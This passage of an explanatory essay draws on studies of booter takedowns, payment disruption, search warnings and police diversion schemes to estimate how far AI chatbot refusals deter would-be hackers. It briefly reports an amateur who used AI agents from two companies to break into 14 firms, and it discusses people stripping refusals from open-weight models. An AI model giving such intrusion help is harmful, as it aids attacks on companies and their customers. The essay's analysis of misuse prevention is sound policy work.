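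They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. It allowed for the rising trend, the time of year and the date of Easter, since attacks increase in school holidays. They then identified periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions and compared them with the dates of police actions and other events. In a model of this type, a coefficient *b* for an event means that attacks changed by a proportion of

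*eᵇ − 1*

For a group of seizures in December 2018, *b* was −0.393, which corresponds to a fall of about 32%. Multiplying each fall by its duration gives the events' total effect.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent to stopping all attacks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
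| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

The most effective event on this measure happened at HackForums, a large hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. After a phone call from an FBI agent, the forum's owner removed the booter section and banned the adverts. This did not close any booters, but beginners lost the easiest way to find one and the company of other people who used them. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, so some of the community did move.

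Closing Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, had a small and brief effect. Several smaller sites disappeared too, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's attacks, but the market soon recovered. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The rise looks more like retaliation than displacement, but it still reduced the overall benefit of the closure.

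The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market, which is clear evidence of displacement. But it did not take in all their customers at once, and those who moved to smaller sites sometimes overwhelmed them. Attacks did not start growing again until March 2019, when one of the closed booters came back under a similar name.

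Collier and colleagues are rightly cautious about cause and effect. They looked for unusual falls in attacks first and then for events to explain them, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make this less likely. For instance, the December 2018 action had no measurable effect on attacks in France, where a separate French-language market may have protected local booters.

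The honeypots also missed some displacement. From March 2019, the attacks they recorded levelled off, while the booters' own published totals kept climbing. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were switching to sending traffic directly from networks of hijacked computers, which honeypots of this kind cannot detect. Anyone relying on honeypots alone would have counted this shift as a lasting success.

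Arrests seem to do less than closures. In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, a later article that draws on interviews with police and booter operators, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) explain that customers and sellers in such markets are scattered around the world but depend on a few people who run the infrastructure. Trade moves fairly smoothly to other sellers when police arrest one, but it has fewer places to go when police take down much of the infrastructure at once.

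### The faster recovery after 2022

On 14 December 2022, the FBI tested this idea on a larger scale by seizing 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating at the time. It seized 13 more domains in May 2023. British police set up fake booters that showed customers a warning, and again bought search adverts. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) evaluated the campaign in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

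More than half of the booters in the first round of seizures came back, typically within a day. All of those in the second round came back, typically within two days. The first round reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and the second made almost no difference. By the same measure as before, the first round's effect was equivalent to 1 to 2.5 weeks without attacks, less than that of the HackForums closure.

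Most customers did not follow the booters to their new addresses. Visits to the revived sites were 80–90% lower than before the seizures, even though many of the sites looked identical to the old ones. But attacks returned to their former level within weeks, so much of the demand must have gone somewhere else.

*Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to a scattering of smaller services. The two major booters that had survived the seizures stayed at about the same level. Many casual customers may also have stopped while a few heavy users launched enough extra attacks to make up for them, because visit counts don't show how many attacks each person launches. AI companies could make the same mistake as the hypothetical police officer if they treated a fall in harmful requests on their own service as a fall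 in crime.

Very few of the visitors used a tool to disguise their location, which suggests that most were not experienced criminals. The market that served them still recovered. Even beginners can easily move to a new site when someone else does the technical work and the new site works like the old one.

### The customers who lost PayPal

Changing how customers pay seems to stop more of them than changing the website's address. In 2015, researchers posed as buyers at nearly two dozen booters to identify the booters' PayPal accounts, and PayPal began closing those accounts. The share of booters still active fell from 70–80% to about 50% within a day or two and eventually to around 10%, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a news site about computer crime. More than half a dozen switched to Bitcoin and lost many of their active customers.

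The best data come from vDOS, a booter that launched 915,000 attacks in two years, according to Brunt, Pandey and McCoy's *Booted*. A hacker leaked its database, so researchers could see what individual customers did before and after the change. Collier and colleagues cite Brunt and colleagues' finding that only 11% of those who had paid by PayPal moved to Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy likewise found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that people who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch.

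vDOS's monthly PayPal income fell by $12,458, or 44%, while its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, according to research quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2017). Bitcoin therefore replaced about half of the lost income, although only about one in nine PayPal customers had switched. Those who switched may have been the biggest spenders, or Bitcoin may have brought in new customers. The number of attacks vDOS launched each month fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 to just under 60,000.

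Nobody knows how many of the other 89% stopped attacking people, because the database covers only one booter and cannot show who bought from a rival that still took cards. But PayPal acted against many booters at once, so customers had fewer rivals to choose from. The episode suggests that a moderately awkward step, such as learning to use Bitcoin in 2015, can deter most casual customers but affect the people who provide most of a booter's income much less.

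### Moving to a rival chatbot

The easiest option for a blocked user is to switch to another mainstream chatbot. Even a 13-year-old can do this, because it takes no new skill and is usually free. The amateur who broke into 14 companies already used agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if one had banned him, he would still have had the other.

What the user finds there depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose he will try three chatbots, and each refuses this kind of request nine times in ten. If the refusals are independent of one another, all three will refuse him with a probability of

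*0.9³ ≈ 0.73*

and he gets help about 27% of the time. If two of the chatbots always refuse and the third always complies, he gets help every time, even though the three together are stricter with him in two cases out of three. One permissive service can undo the work of several careful ones, provided that users know about it.

That condition matters because, as the HackForums case suggests, beginners may struggle when nobody tells them where to look. A well-known lax chatbot would attract far more blocked users than an equally lax but obscure one. Treating refusals as independent in the calculation also overstates the user's chance of getting help, because models that learn from similar examples will often refuse the same requests.

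An impatient user may give up after the first refusal, especially if he believes that all chatbots follow the same rules. Companies could make this more likely by agreeing on which cyberattack requests to refuse. Their safeguards could differ, as long as users seldom succeed by switching to another chatbot.

### Moving to an uncensored model

Open-weight models, which run without their makers' supervision, are a more serious option for blocked users. Some people remove the refusals from such models, and others publish models that never had any. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. In a test of 84 of these chosen at random, all were uncensored, so probably fewer than 4% of the 11,598 were misidentified.

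Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, and the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. Downloads don't measure criminal use. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation, and people use uncensored models for erotic role-play as well as for malicious code and help with hacking. But the download counts do show that a determined user can easily find an uncensored model.

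Running a model at home is harder than opening another chatbot, because the user has to choose a model, install it and own a computer powerful enough to run it. Experienced members of criminal forums give newcomers detailed instructions, and a teenager who builds his own gaming PC could manage it in an evening, but a pupil with only a school laptop probably could not. If the vDOS customers are any guide, many casual users would give up. The comparison is loose, though, because installing software is free and does not require anyone to buy an unfamiliar currency.

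Anyone who can use a website can also use an uncensored model without installing anything. The same researchers found 52 such web applications, some of which offered hacking assistance or malicious code. Some of the applications charge a subscription.

Until recently, the poor quality of unrestricted models also held back blocked users. But the forum evidence for this ends in July 2026, and open-weight models have improved since.

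Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is the clearest example. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so even with this material removed, the new model scored 48 points higher.

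Leaving material out of a model's training has one advantage over refusals, because a user who downloads the model can remove its refusals but can't recover the missing material that way. The score of 81% suggests that this protection is limited, perhaps because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which no company would want to leave out.

A test score does not show what a beginner could do with the model. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most beginners would have to use a copy on somebody else's servers. The company that owns those servers can filter requests and close accounts if it chooses to. People with money or experience can avoid that supervision by renting their own servers, and open models are now good enough to be worth using this way.

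Hosting sites could make these models harder to find, much as HackForums did with booters. Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them. A third of the models in the study had also spread to five other platforms, so removing them from one site would leave many copies elsewhere. Police can shut down a booter by seizing its servers, but a downloaded model keeps working even after every website has deleted it.

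### Criminal chatbots and old scripts

Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT suit very few beginners whose requests other AI models have refused, because so many of these products are useless or fraudulent. Some forum members show newcomers how to build cheaper alternatives, and they evidently see little point in paying. Forum regulars are best able to switch to criminal chatbots because they know which sellers have a good reputation, but they can often manage without the product.

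The simplest alternatives for blocked users are ready-made scripts and booters, which predate chatbots. Almost anyone whom a model refuses a simple attack tool can still use these to carry out a simple attack. For denial-of-service attacks, this displacement to another method takes almost no extra effort and may even save time, because a booter works immediately and a script from a chatbot might not.

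For more difficult crimes, an old script is a poor substitute for a capable agent. How much harm a refusal prevents therefore depends on how well the alternative works as well as on how many people switch. Suppose that everyone would have attempted the crime with the model's help, with a probability of success *p₁*. If a share *s* of them switch after a refusal and succeed with probability *q*, the refusal prevents a proportion of successful attacks equal to

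*1 − s × q / p₁*

Suppose again that a model would have given users a 60% chance of success, and that after a refusal half of them switch to an alternative and half give up. If the alternative gives them a 55% chance, the refusal prevents about 54% of the successful attacks, almost entirely because of the users who gave up. If the alternative gives them only a 5% chance, the refusal prevents about 96%. Even if everyone switched to that alternative, the refusal would prevent about 92%.

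The figures are invented, but they show why refusals can still be useful when a large share of blocked users switch to other tools. An unskilled user who wants an agent to break into a company loses most of his capability if he has to use scripts instead, but keeps most of it if he can find an uncensored agent that is nearly as good.

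## Warnings shown at the moment of search

A refusal can include a message that what the user wants is a crime, that it hurts people, or that there are legal alternatives. Police, charities and technology companies have tried such messages on people searching for something illegal. Some of the trials were about booters. The largest were about child sexual abuse material, a far graver and more stigmatised offence than most teenage hacking. But these trials come closest to a chatbot's refusal, because the service blocked the request as well as showing a message.

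### The British search adverts

After HackForums banned adverts for booters in 2016, one booter bought adverts on Google. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency also bought Google adverts, which appeared when someone in Britain searched for terms such as "booter services" or "is hacking wrong". They warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal, and they linked to a page about the harm to victims, the consequences for attackers and lawful ways to use an interest in computers.

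Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, setting both series to 100 in June 2016. In 2017, attacks rose with a slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, almost flat. British attacks stayed level until August 2018, when they jumped and began to grow again.

This comparison is an informal version of a method called difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect as

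*(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)*

As in the displacement quotient, *T* stands for the treated place and *C* for the control, before (0) and after (1). For the two slopes, the formula gives

*(−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8*

Subtracting the control country's change removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as the closure of a booter that both used. The method assumes parallel trends: without the adverts, the two countries would have changed by the same amount. That is plausible because British and American booter users share a language and many forums. But attacks on Britain were already growing more slowly in 2017, so the match was not perfect.

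An event that affected only Britain could also make the adverts look more effective than they were. On 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with the booter vDOS. Attacks on British targets fell by about 20% for three weeks, while attacks on American targets hardly changed. That three-week fall cannot explain why British attacks stayed flat until August. Police visits might explain it. As Moneva and Leukfeldt point out, officers were visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops during the same period. The adverts, the visits or both could have kept attacks down.

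Google displayed the adverts about 12,700 times in January 2018, and people clicked on them 517 times. If the adverts held back attacks across the country, most of the effect probably came from people who read the warning and did not click. A single sentence in a refusal could work the same way.

Collier and colleagues think newcomers join because booter users tell each other that the attacks do little harm and are effectively legal. They think the adverts worked by contradicting this, not by making people weigh the risk of punishment. The flat line fits their explanation, since the adverts could have kept newcomers out while existing customers carried on. But they counted attacks rather than attackers, so their data cannot show who stopped.

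### Seven campaigns in six countries

Dutch police adopted the idea in 2021 and later coordinated a campaign with five other countries. Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the British result would hold elsewhere. They evaluated two Dutch campaigns in 2021 and one each in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden between December 2021 and March 2022. They left out a third Dutch campaign because it started only three weeks after the second ended.

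The data covered about 2.06 million attacks and came from the same honeypot network as the British study. Moneva and Leukfeldt chose controls from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, which ran no adverts. They applied difference-in-differences to the logarithm of weekly attacks, so that the result could be read as a percentage change and extreme weeks had less influence. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the adverts had no effect.

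| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January to April 2021 | +5.8% | 0.65 |
| Netherlands, August to December 2021 | +29.6% | 0.03 |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −26.9% | 0.11 |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14.1% | 0.57 |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7.4% | 0.74 |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36.1% | 0.02 |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3.1% | 0.84 |

Five of the seven results were not statistically significant, and the other two were in opposite directions. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that the adverts did not clearly reduce attacks in the short term, and that police should not justify them solely as a way to do so.

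The study's estimates are too imprecise to show that the adverts were useless. Each estimate compares a single country with three or four others. For Denmark, the published standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall in attacks of about 52% to a rise of about 12%, so the adverts could have halved attacks there without the study being able to confirm it.

The honeypots also record the victim's location, not the attacker's. On one booter, 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets (48%) came from within the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of attacks by Dutch customers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by about 10%, which would be hard to detect.

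The choice of controls is another weakness. Moneva and Leukfeldt dropped countries with mismatched earlier trends from the comparison until the remaining differences were no longer significant. This is a reasonable way to find similar countries, but countries with similar earlier trends could still diverge later. All seven comparisons also included France and Germany, so an unusual few months in either country would have affected several results.

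These results may differ from the British one for several reasons. The British police visits may have caused most of the effect, or may have made the adverts more believable. The British adverts all used legal warnings, while some of the later ones appealed to players' consideration for each other. The last round also covered other kinds of hacking, so some of its adverts were unrelated to the attacks that the honeypots measured. The original finding may also have been a coincidence, which is always possible when only one country has received a measure.

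The adverts are cheap. Moneva and Leukfeldt put the usual price at $1 to $3 a click, so the 4,457 clicks in the first Dutch campaign would have cost roughly $4,500 to $13,400.

### Banners on computers under attack

A search advert appears before someone has chosen a target, whereas the banners in the honeypot experiments appeared when an intruder was already trying to use somebody else's computer. Those banners shortened intrusions more consistently than they prevented them. For example, Moneva and Leukfeldt cite Maimon and colleagues (2014), who found that intrusions were shorter but no less frequent.

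Criminologists call this pattern restrictive deterrence, in which an offender keeps offending but limits what he does to reduce the risk of being caught. A shorter intrusion may do less damage, although an intruder who knows what he wants may take it faster.

Automated programs make it hard to interpret the banner's lack of effect on the number of intrusions. If programs carried out 80% of intrusions and ignored the banner, turning away 30% of the human intruders would reduce total intrusions by only 6%. Programs could also distort the results on how long intrusions lasted. The criminologist Thomas Holt offered two other explanations for the weak results: intruders' curiosity and their friends' support outweigh the warning, and intruders use tools to hide their identity.

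Warnings have worked better in experiments where the participants were more likely to be human. Researchers at the University of Tasmania built a fake men's fitness website and placed adverts on it for a "barely legal" pornography site. People who clicked an advert saw one of seven warnings or, in the control group, none. Smith reports in *Chatbots and warning messages* (2024) that every warning substantially reduced the number who went on to the site. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programmes, gives online warnings of this kind its top rating, "Effective".

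These experiments were randomised, so they are stronger evidence than the police adverts. But the participants were men who had clicked on an advert on impulse and could stop without abandoning a plan. The same may be true of a beginner who clicks on a booter out of curiosity, but not of an intruder who has spent all evening on one computer.

### The chatbot on Pornhub

The trial on Pornhub's British site looked the most like a chatbot's refusal. Since February 2021, a search there for any term that Pornhub associates with child sexual abuse has produced a warning page instead of results. The list has more than 28,000 terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*. In March 2022, this British charity and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which works to prevent child sexual abuse, added a chatbot called reThink to the page. It told users that such material is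 illegal and gave them details of Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. Its answers were prewritten, and about 80% of the people who used it clicked buttons instead of typing.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), the independent evaluation, measured the share of all searches that triggered the warning. The share was 0.101% in July 2021, when there was only the warning, and 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was also running. In July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month, it was 0.0875%.

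These figures suggest that the chatbot reduced searches by 20% if July 2021 is the right comparison, or by 8% if July 2023 is. Either estimate could be wrong, because searches may have been falling for other reasons and Pornhub changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, just before the chatbot was switched off. The evaluation also had no control group. Pornhub showed the warning without the chatbot in the rest of the world, so data from another country might have provided one.

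The effect of the warning itself is unknown, because the data begin five months after Pornhub introduced it. Smith, writing for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, argues that one warning was enough in 82% of the sessions that triggered any. But no comparison group made the same searches without a warning, and people had little reason to repeat a search that had produced no results. Kireyev's analysis of chatbot conversations illustrates why a comparison group matters, since most of the GPT-4 Turbo users who left after a refusal would have left after an answer as well.

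Scanlan and colleagues could not see whether people moved to other sites. They acknowledge that some users may have taken the warning to mean only that Pornhub did not have the material, and looked for it elsewhere. But many stayed, and in sessions that began with a banned search, people watched about as many videos as in other warned sessions, though they made 80% fewer searches. This suggests that some people will accept a legal substitute if it is immediately available. A chatbot could offer a young hacker one by suggesting a practice system in the same reply as its refusal.

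In 5,637 sessions, fewer than 0.3% of those that triggered a warning, people kept making banned searches no matter how many warnings they saw. The chatbot also became less appealing, and requests for information fell most sharply after its first three months. Scanlan and colleagues think the same people were seeing the same message repeatedly, and suggest changing it for returning visitors.

The helpline was also closed at about 10pm, when people used the chatbot most. It closed at 9pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5pm on Fridays, and stayed closed all weekend.

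### A new message on Google

Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child abuse material since 2013. Until 2025, most versions mainly told people how to report the material. In February 2025, Google changed the message in 11 countries to emphasise the consequences of searching for the material. In all of them except South Korea, the new message also linked directly to a local organisation offering confidential help.

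In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied whether people searched for this material again in the same session. The two lead authors work at Google, which gave them access to about 697,000 sessions in nine of the countries where Google showed a warning. They compared these with about 372,000 sessions in Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google blocked the material but showed no warning.

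The new message reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). When Umbach and colleagues used only European countries, the reduction was 5.6 points. Both figures compare the new message with the old one. The researchers did not test the effect of showing a warning compared with showing none, which could be larger.

The result is reasonably strong but has some weaknesses. Umbach and colleagues had only three weeks of data from before the change to check that the trends were parallel. In another test, the control group was people in the same countries who searched in a different language, but the two groups' earlier trends did not match. News stories also affected the data. When Danish police arrested a former politician in March 2025, many Danes probably made a single search out of curiosity. This reduced the share of repeat searches in the control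 group and hid some of the effect for two weeks.

Umbach and colleagues measured only what happened within one session on Google. In Google's records, a person who gave up looks the same as one who closed the page and opened a browser for the dark web, the part of the internet designed for anonymous use. AI companies have the same problem when a user leaves after a refusal. Even the best of these trials cannot establish how many offences a warning prevented.

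### Why the response rates differ so much

Between March 2022 and August 2023, the reThink chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. It received 1,656 requests for details of help and led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably contacted it because of the chatbot or the warning. Together they made at least 68 calls and chats. These numbers are much smaller than those for the police adverts.

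The highest click rate comes from Ahmia.fi, a dark web search engine that also blocks searches for child abuse material. According to Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways*, 12% of the site's warnings over 140 days led to a click on a source of help.

| Message | Times shown | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adverts, January 2018 | 12,700 | 517 clicks | 4.1% |
| British adverts, about two weeks in 2020 | 5.32 million | More than 57,000 clicks | 1.1% |
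| Dutch adverts, early 2021 | 71,475 | 4,457 clicks | 6.2% |
| reThink chatbot, requests | 2.8 million | 1,656 requests for details of help | 0.06% |
| reThink chatbot, visits | 2.8 million | 490 visits to the helpline's website | 0.02% |
| Google's new message, 2025 | About 697,000 sessions | About 5,000 sessions with a click for help | 0.73% |
| Ahmia.fi warnings, 2025 | More than 3 million | More than 380,000 clicks for help | 12% |

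The hundredfold difference in response rates is a poor measure of how well adverts work compared with chatbots, because the responses mean different things. A person might click on an advert about denial-of-service attacks out of idle interest, and the click commits him to nothing. Someone who asks for help to stop searching for child abuse material has to admit, at least to himself, that he has a serious problem.

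The rates also have different denominators. Those for the adverts and the reThink chatbot are per display, so one person may be counted many times, while Google's is per session. If the average person on Pornhub triggered the chatbot ten times, its request rate per person would be 0.6% instead of 0.06%. People who wanted help could also ignore the chatbot and use the link on the warning page. Only about 20% of new visitors to the helpline's page for people arriving from Pornhub's British site and its sister sites came through the chatbot.

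The audiences also differed. People who search for "how to ddos" may be gamers who have just lost their connection or students writing an essay, and they have no reason to avoid an official page. The British rate fell from 4.1% to 1.1% as the campaign grew, perhaps because the later adverts reached many more people with only a passing interest. Ahmia.fi's users had made the effort to reach the dark web, but their searches returned nothing, and the help they were offered was anonymous and one click away.

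Most later schemes have had rates closer to Google's. Nominet reports that Project Intercept, which the Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs with technology companies, has blocked more than 70 million attempts to reach child abuse material (*more than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*). About 700,000 users, or 1%, went on to a source of help. Safeline, a British charity, reports that the project operates in 131 countries and that its warnings now also appear in AI chatbots.

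An AI company that offers young hackers a link to a course or an adviser should therefore expect a low response rate. The response rate is also a poor measure of prevention, because a person can take the warning seriously without clicking on anything. But even a low rate can matter. After Google changed its message, the British helpline's website gained about 33 visitors a day.

### Threats, disapproval and offers of help

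Most warnings use one or more of four messages, which the Lucy Faithfull Foundation identified through research with arrested offenders. The messages are that the act is a crime, that it harms people, that it has consequences for the offender and his family, and that he can get help to stop. The foundation puts all four in its warnings, hoping that at least one will affect each reader.

The Dutch police compared advert wordings over 14 weeks in 2021. A typical legal advert stated that denial-of-service attacks are a crime under Dutch law. A social advert began "DDoS ruins it for everyone" and included the question of whether the reader wanted a prank to stop his friends from playing. (A DDoS, or distributed denial-of-service, attack uses many computers at once.) The social adverts attracted the most clicks. Moneva and Leukfeldt warn that the most clicked advert is not necessarily the one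 that changes behaviour. The British adverts, which may have had the largest effect, were all legal warnings.

Friends' disapproval could matter a great deal to teenagers who hack for status. But a police advert can only claim that other players disapprove, and the same would be true of a chatbot. A boy whose friends admire his attacks knows that the claim is false about them.

In the Tasmanian experiments, messages that offered confidential treatment deterred men about as well as legal threats did. This suggests that a refusal can include an offer of help without losing its deterrent effect. The reason may be that any well-timed warning interrupts the person and shows him that somebody has noticed.

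The largest test of wording took place on Ahmia.fi. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) wrote eight messages, one negative and one positive on each of four themes: the law, the harm to children, the reader's ability to change, and the distress the habit causes him. For example, the negative legal message mentioned the risk of losing relationships, a job or freedom, while the positive one presented getting help as a way to keep them. A ninth, neutral message had none of this content.

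The experiment lasted 70 days. On nine days out of every ten, everyone saw the same message that day, and on the tenth the site chose one at random for each search. Each message was scheduled once on every day of the week, so that differences between days could not favour any of them. All eight messages led to more clicks on a self-help programme than the neutral one, and the messages about harm led to the most.

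Clicks for help rose from 8.73% of warnings in the 70 days before the experiment to 15.67% during it. Some of that increase may have come from the new layout, which put the link to the programme first, while the old page offered several links. This doesn't affect the comparison between messages, since they all used the new layout. But that comparison measured clicks for help, not whether people stopped making these searches.

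On the real site, the harm messages were best at getting people to seek help, which an earlier survey by some of the same researchers had not predicted. People in that survey rated messages about the law and harm as most likely to stop someone searching, but messages about relieving distress and being able to change as most likely to make someone seek help. Since people's opinions about which warning would work are an uncertain guide, an AI company would do better to test its wording on actual requests.

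Messages about harm also suit the dark web better than legal threats do, because users know that police can seldom trace them there. On a chatbot, a warning about monitoring is often easier to believe, since the company may have the user's email address and a record of the conversation. But harm messages may still suit young hackers, because many of them think of hacking as victimless and a sentence about the victim could tell them something new.

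### Defiance and allure

Warnings can also annoy people or make the forbidden thing more attractive. Scanlan and colleagues read a sample of 132 conversations with the reThink chatbot and found it had mishandled about half of the ones where people typed their own words. Some users swore at it, and several insisted they had done nothing wrong. The chatbot's fixed replies probably made this worse, since it could not tell an accidental search from a deliberate one or answer a simple objection. Some helpline callers only wanted the warning removed and became angry when staff could not do it.

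An angry person may swear at a warning and still stop. Defiance means offending more because of the warning, and these trials provide little direct evidence of it. The 29.6% rise in attacks during the second Dutch campaign could be an example, but chance or some unrelated event in the Netherlands is a more likely explanation. The first Dutch campaign also targeted booter users and had no such effect, and attacks declined during the second campaign, even though their average level was higher than before it.

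Collier and colleagues cite more worrying research by Isak Ladegaard, which found that sales on online drug markets seemed to rise after the press reported harsh sentences. Such reports can act as advertising, because readers learn from them that the market exists and that people make money there. Search adverts carry less of this risk because they appear only to people who are already looking for the service. Refusals also carry less of it because the user has already raised the subject, provided that the model does not describe crimes he had not thought of.

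Smith gives some support to the theory that forbidding something makes it more tempting, listing the enjoyment of forbidden things among the motives of people who search for illegal images. The trials cannot show how common this reaction is, because their results are averages. If a warning stopped ten people and encouraged two, the researchers would record a net reduction of eight.

Warnings can also frighten people who have done nothing illegal. A married father, whom Smith calls Alex, rang the helpline after seeing a warning on Pornhub and said he had been looking only for legal adult pornography. His fear of prosecution affected his sleep and eating, and he had stopped watching pornography altogether. A chatbot that similarly frightened a curious teenager might put him off a lawful interest in computer security.

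## Diversion programmes for young hackers

Search adverts reach people the police have not identified. Police in Britain and the Netherlands also approach young hackers in person and try to steer them away from offending or prosecution and towards lawful activity. Criminologists call this diversion. Britain's main programme, Cyber Choices, is for people at risk of getting involved in cybercrime. The Dutch Hack_Right programme is for people the police have already caught, and it can replace a sentence or run alongside one.

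### How Cyber Choices works

The National Crime Agency leads Cyber Choices, and regional and local police do most of the face-to-face work. Cases often start with a list of customers, which police may find when they investigate a booter or a seller of hacking tools. Bada and colleagues describe a 2014 operation against buyers of Blackshades, a program for taking control of other people's computers. British police followed up with 80 visits and many letters and emails. Schools notice other cases. Safer Derbyshire's *Derbyshire Cyber Choices Toolkit*, which is for professionals worried about a young person, includes a guide to help schools decide what to do.

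The mildest response is a "cease and desist" letter, which tells the recipient to stop a particular activity or risk prosecution. When officers visit a young person, they discuss what they suspect, explain the Computer Misuse Act (Britain's main law against hacking) and mention that the young person could lose their equipment or internet access. They also discuss lawful uses for the young person's skills.

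Police invite some people, usually those whose offending they consider more serious, to a workshop they run with security companies. It is a full day of talks and advice on the law, training and jobs. Attendance is voluntary, and young participants must bring a parent or guardian. Officers also assess each person's risks and draw up an individual plan, which may involve a charity, a course or closer supervision at home and school.

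The programme received 1,077 referrals between December 2017 and April 2025, roughly 150 a year. Follow-up has been patchy. For some early referrals, the agency had no central record that anyone had delivered the intervention. In these cases, its evaluators counted the intervention as delivered even if they knew only that officers had been asked to deliver it.

### What the participants said

The Cambridge study by Bada and colleagues is the fullest account of how people respond to Cyber Choices. In February 2020, the researchers began surveying people who had received a letter or visit, or attended a workshop, in the previous two years. Data protection rules prevented the researchers from contacting these people, so the National Crime Agency forwarded 182 invitations for them. The researchers analysed 23 responses, a response rate of about 13%. The rate was lower among customers of the booter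 Webstresser, with 12 of the 137 invited taking part.

Respondents could give several answers about how they got involved. Sixteen said through their own research and ten through friends they had met playing online games. Nine mentioned forums or online communities, and nine mentioned friends they had met elsewhere online. Many therefore seem to have taught themselves while also being in contact with others online. The most common motives were fun (13 people), an interesting challenge (12), improving their skills (10) and proving themselves to others (8). Five wanted revenge and only two wanted money. A lecture on the law would do little to help the respondent who wrote of having felt "worthless and depressed and lonely".

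The survey also provides evidence on whether young offenders know that booter attacks are illegal, a point on which the National Crime Agency has contradicted itself. Fourteen of the 23 respondents said that before the police contacted them they had thought such attacks were always illegal, and another six had thought they sometimes were. Complete ignorance was therefore rare in this group, although respondents may have misremembered what they knew at the time.

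Bada and colleagues measured offending with a list of 14 harmful activities, from cheating at games to using stolen credit cards. They scored each from 0 (never) to 4 (daily) and added up the scores. Someone who launched denial-of-service attacks every week and cheated at games every day would score 7. The average before the intervention was 6.9, but half the respondents scored 3 or less, and one scored 37. Among the 20 people who answered the questions about their behaviour afterwards, nobody's score had risen, and 14 reported no offending at all. Four reported doing something once, and two reported still committing more than one type of offence at least occasionally.

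| Group | Average score before | Average score after | People still offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop (12 people) | 10.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Visits or letters only (11 people) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3 |

Workshop attenders did no better afterwards than people who had only visits or letters, but this is weak evidence that workshops don't help. Offending in both groups fell close to zero, which left little room for a difference, and with only about ten people in each group, the survey would miss all but the largest effects. At least ten of the 12 workshop attenders had also had a police visit, so the survey could test only what a workshop adds to a visit.

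Respondents valued the workshops as a chance to talk about their situation and to hear about careers and lawful ways to develop their skills. Afterwards, two entered "capture the flag" contests (legal hacking competitions), one started an apprenticeship, one took a full-time job and one began online security training.

### Why the survey cannot show cause

The fall in offending is large and statistically significant, but that does not show that the police caused it.

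The sample is very small and self-selected. Fourteen people said they had stopped offending and six said they had not, but the survey provides no information about offending by the other 162 people invited. Someone still attacking websites had little reason to complete a questionnaire that came through the National Crime Agency, even with a promise of anonymity.

Respondents also had to remember how they had behaved before the police first contacted them, which was more than a year earlier for half of them and almost four years for one. People who believe they have changed may exaggerate how badly they used to behave, or play down what they still do.

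Many young hackers would have stopped anyway as they grew up. When Bada and colleagues asked participants why they had stopped or cut down, three mentioned the intervention directly and seven gave reasons it might have influenced, such as learning about the harm to victims. Another six gave unrelated reasons. One had grown up, one was "too lazy tbh", and one had stopped years before the police arrived.

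Police tend to notice people when they are offending unusually often, so their offending is likely to fall afterwards even if nobody intervenes. The survey had no comparison group of people whom the police had identified but not contacted, so it could not show how much of the fall was due to this and to growing up. Bada and colleagues recommended a trial that randomly assigned people to workshops or to letters and visits. Such a trial would show whether workshops work better than the cheaper options, but not whether any of them works better than leaving people alone.

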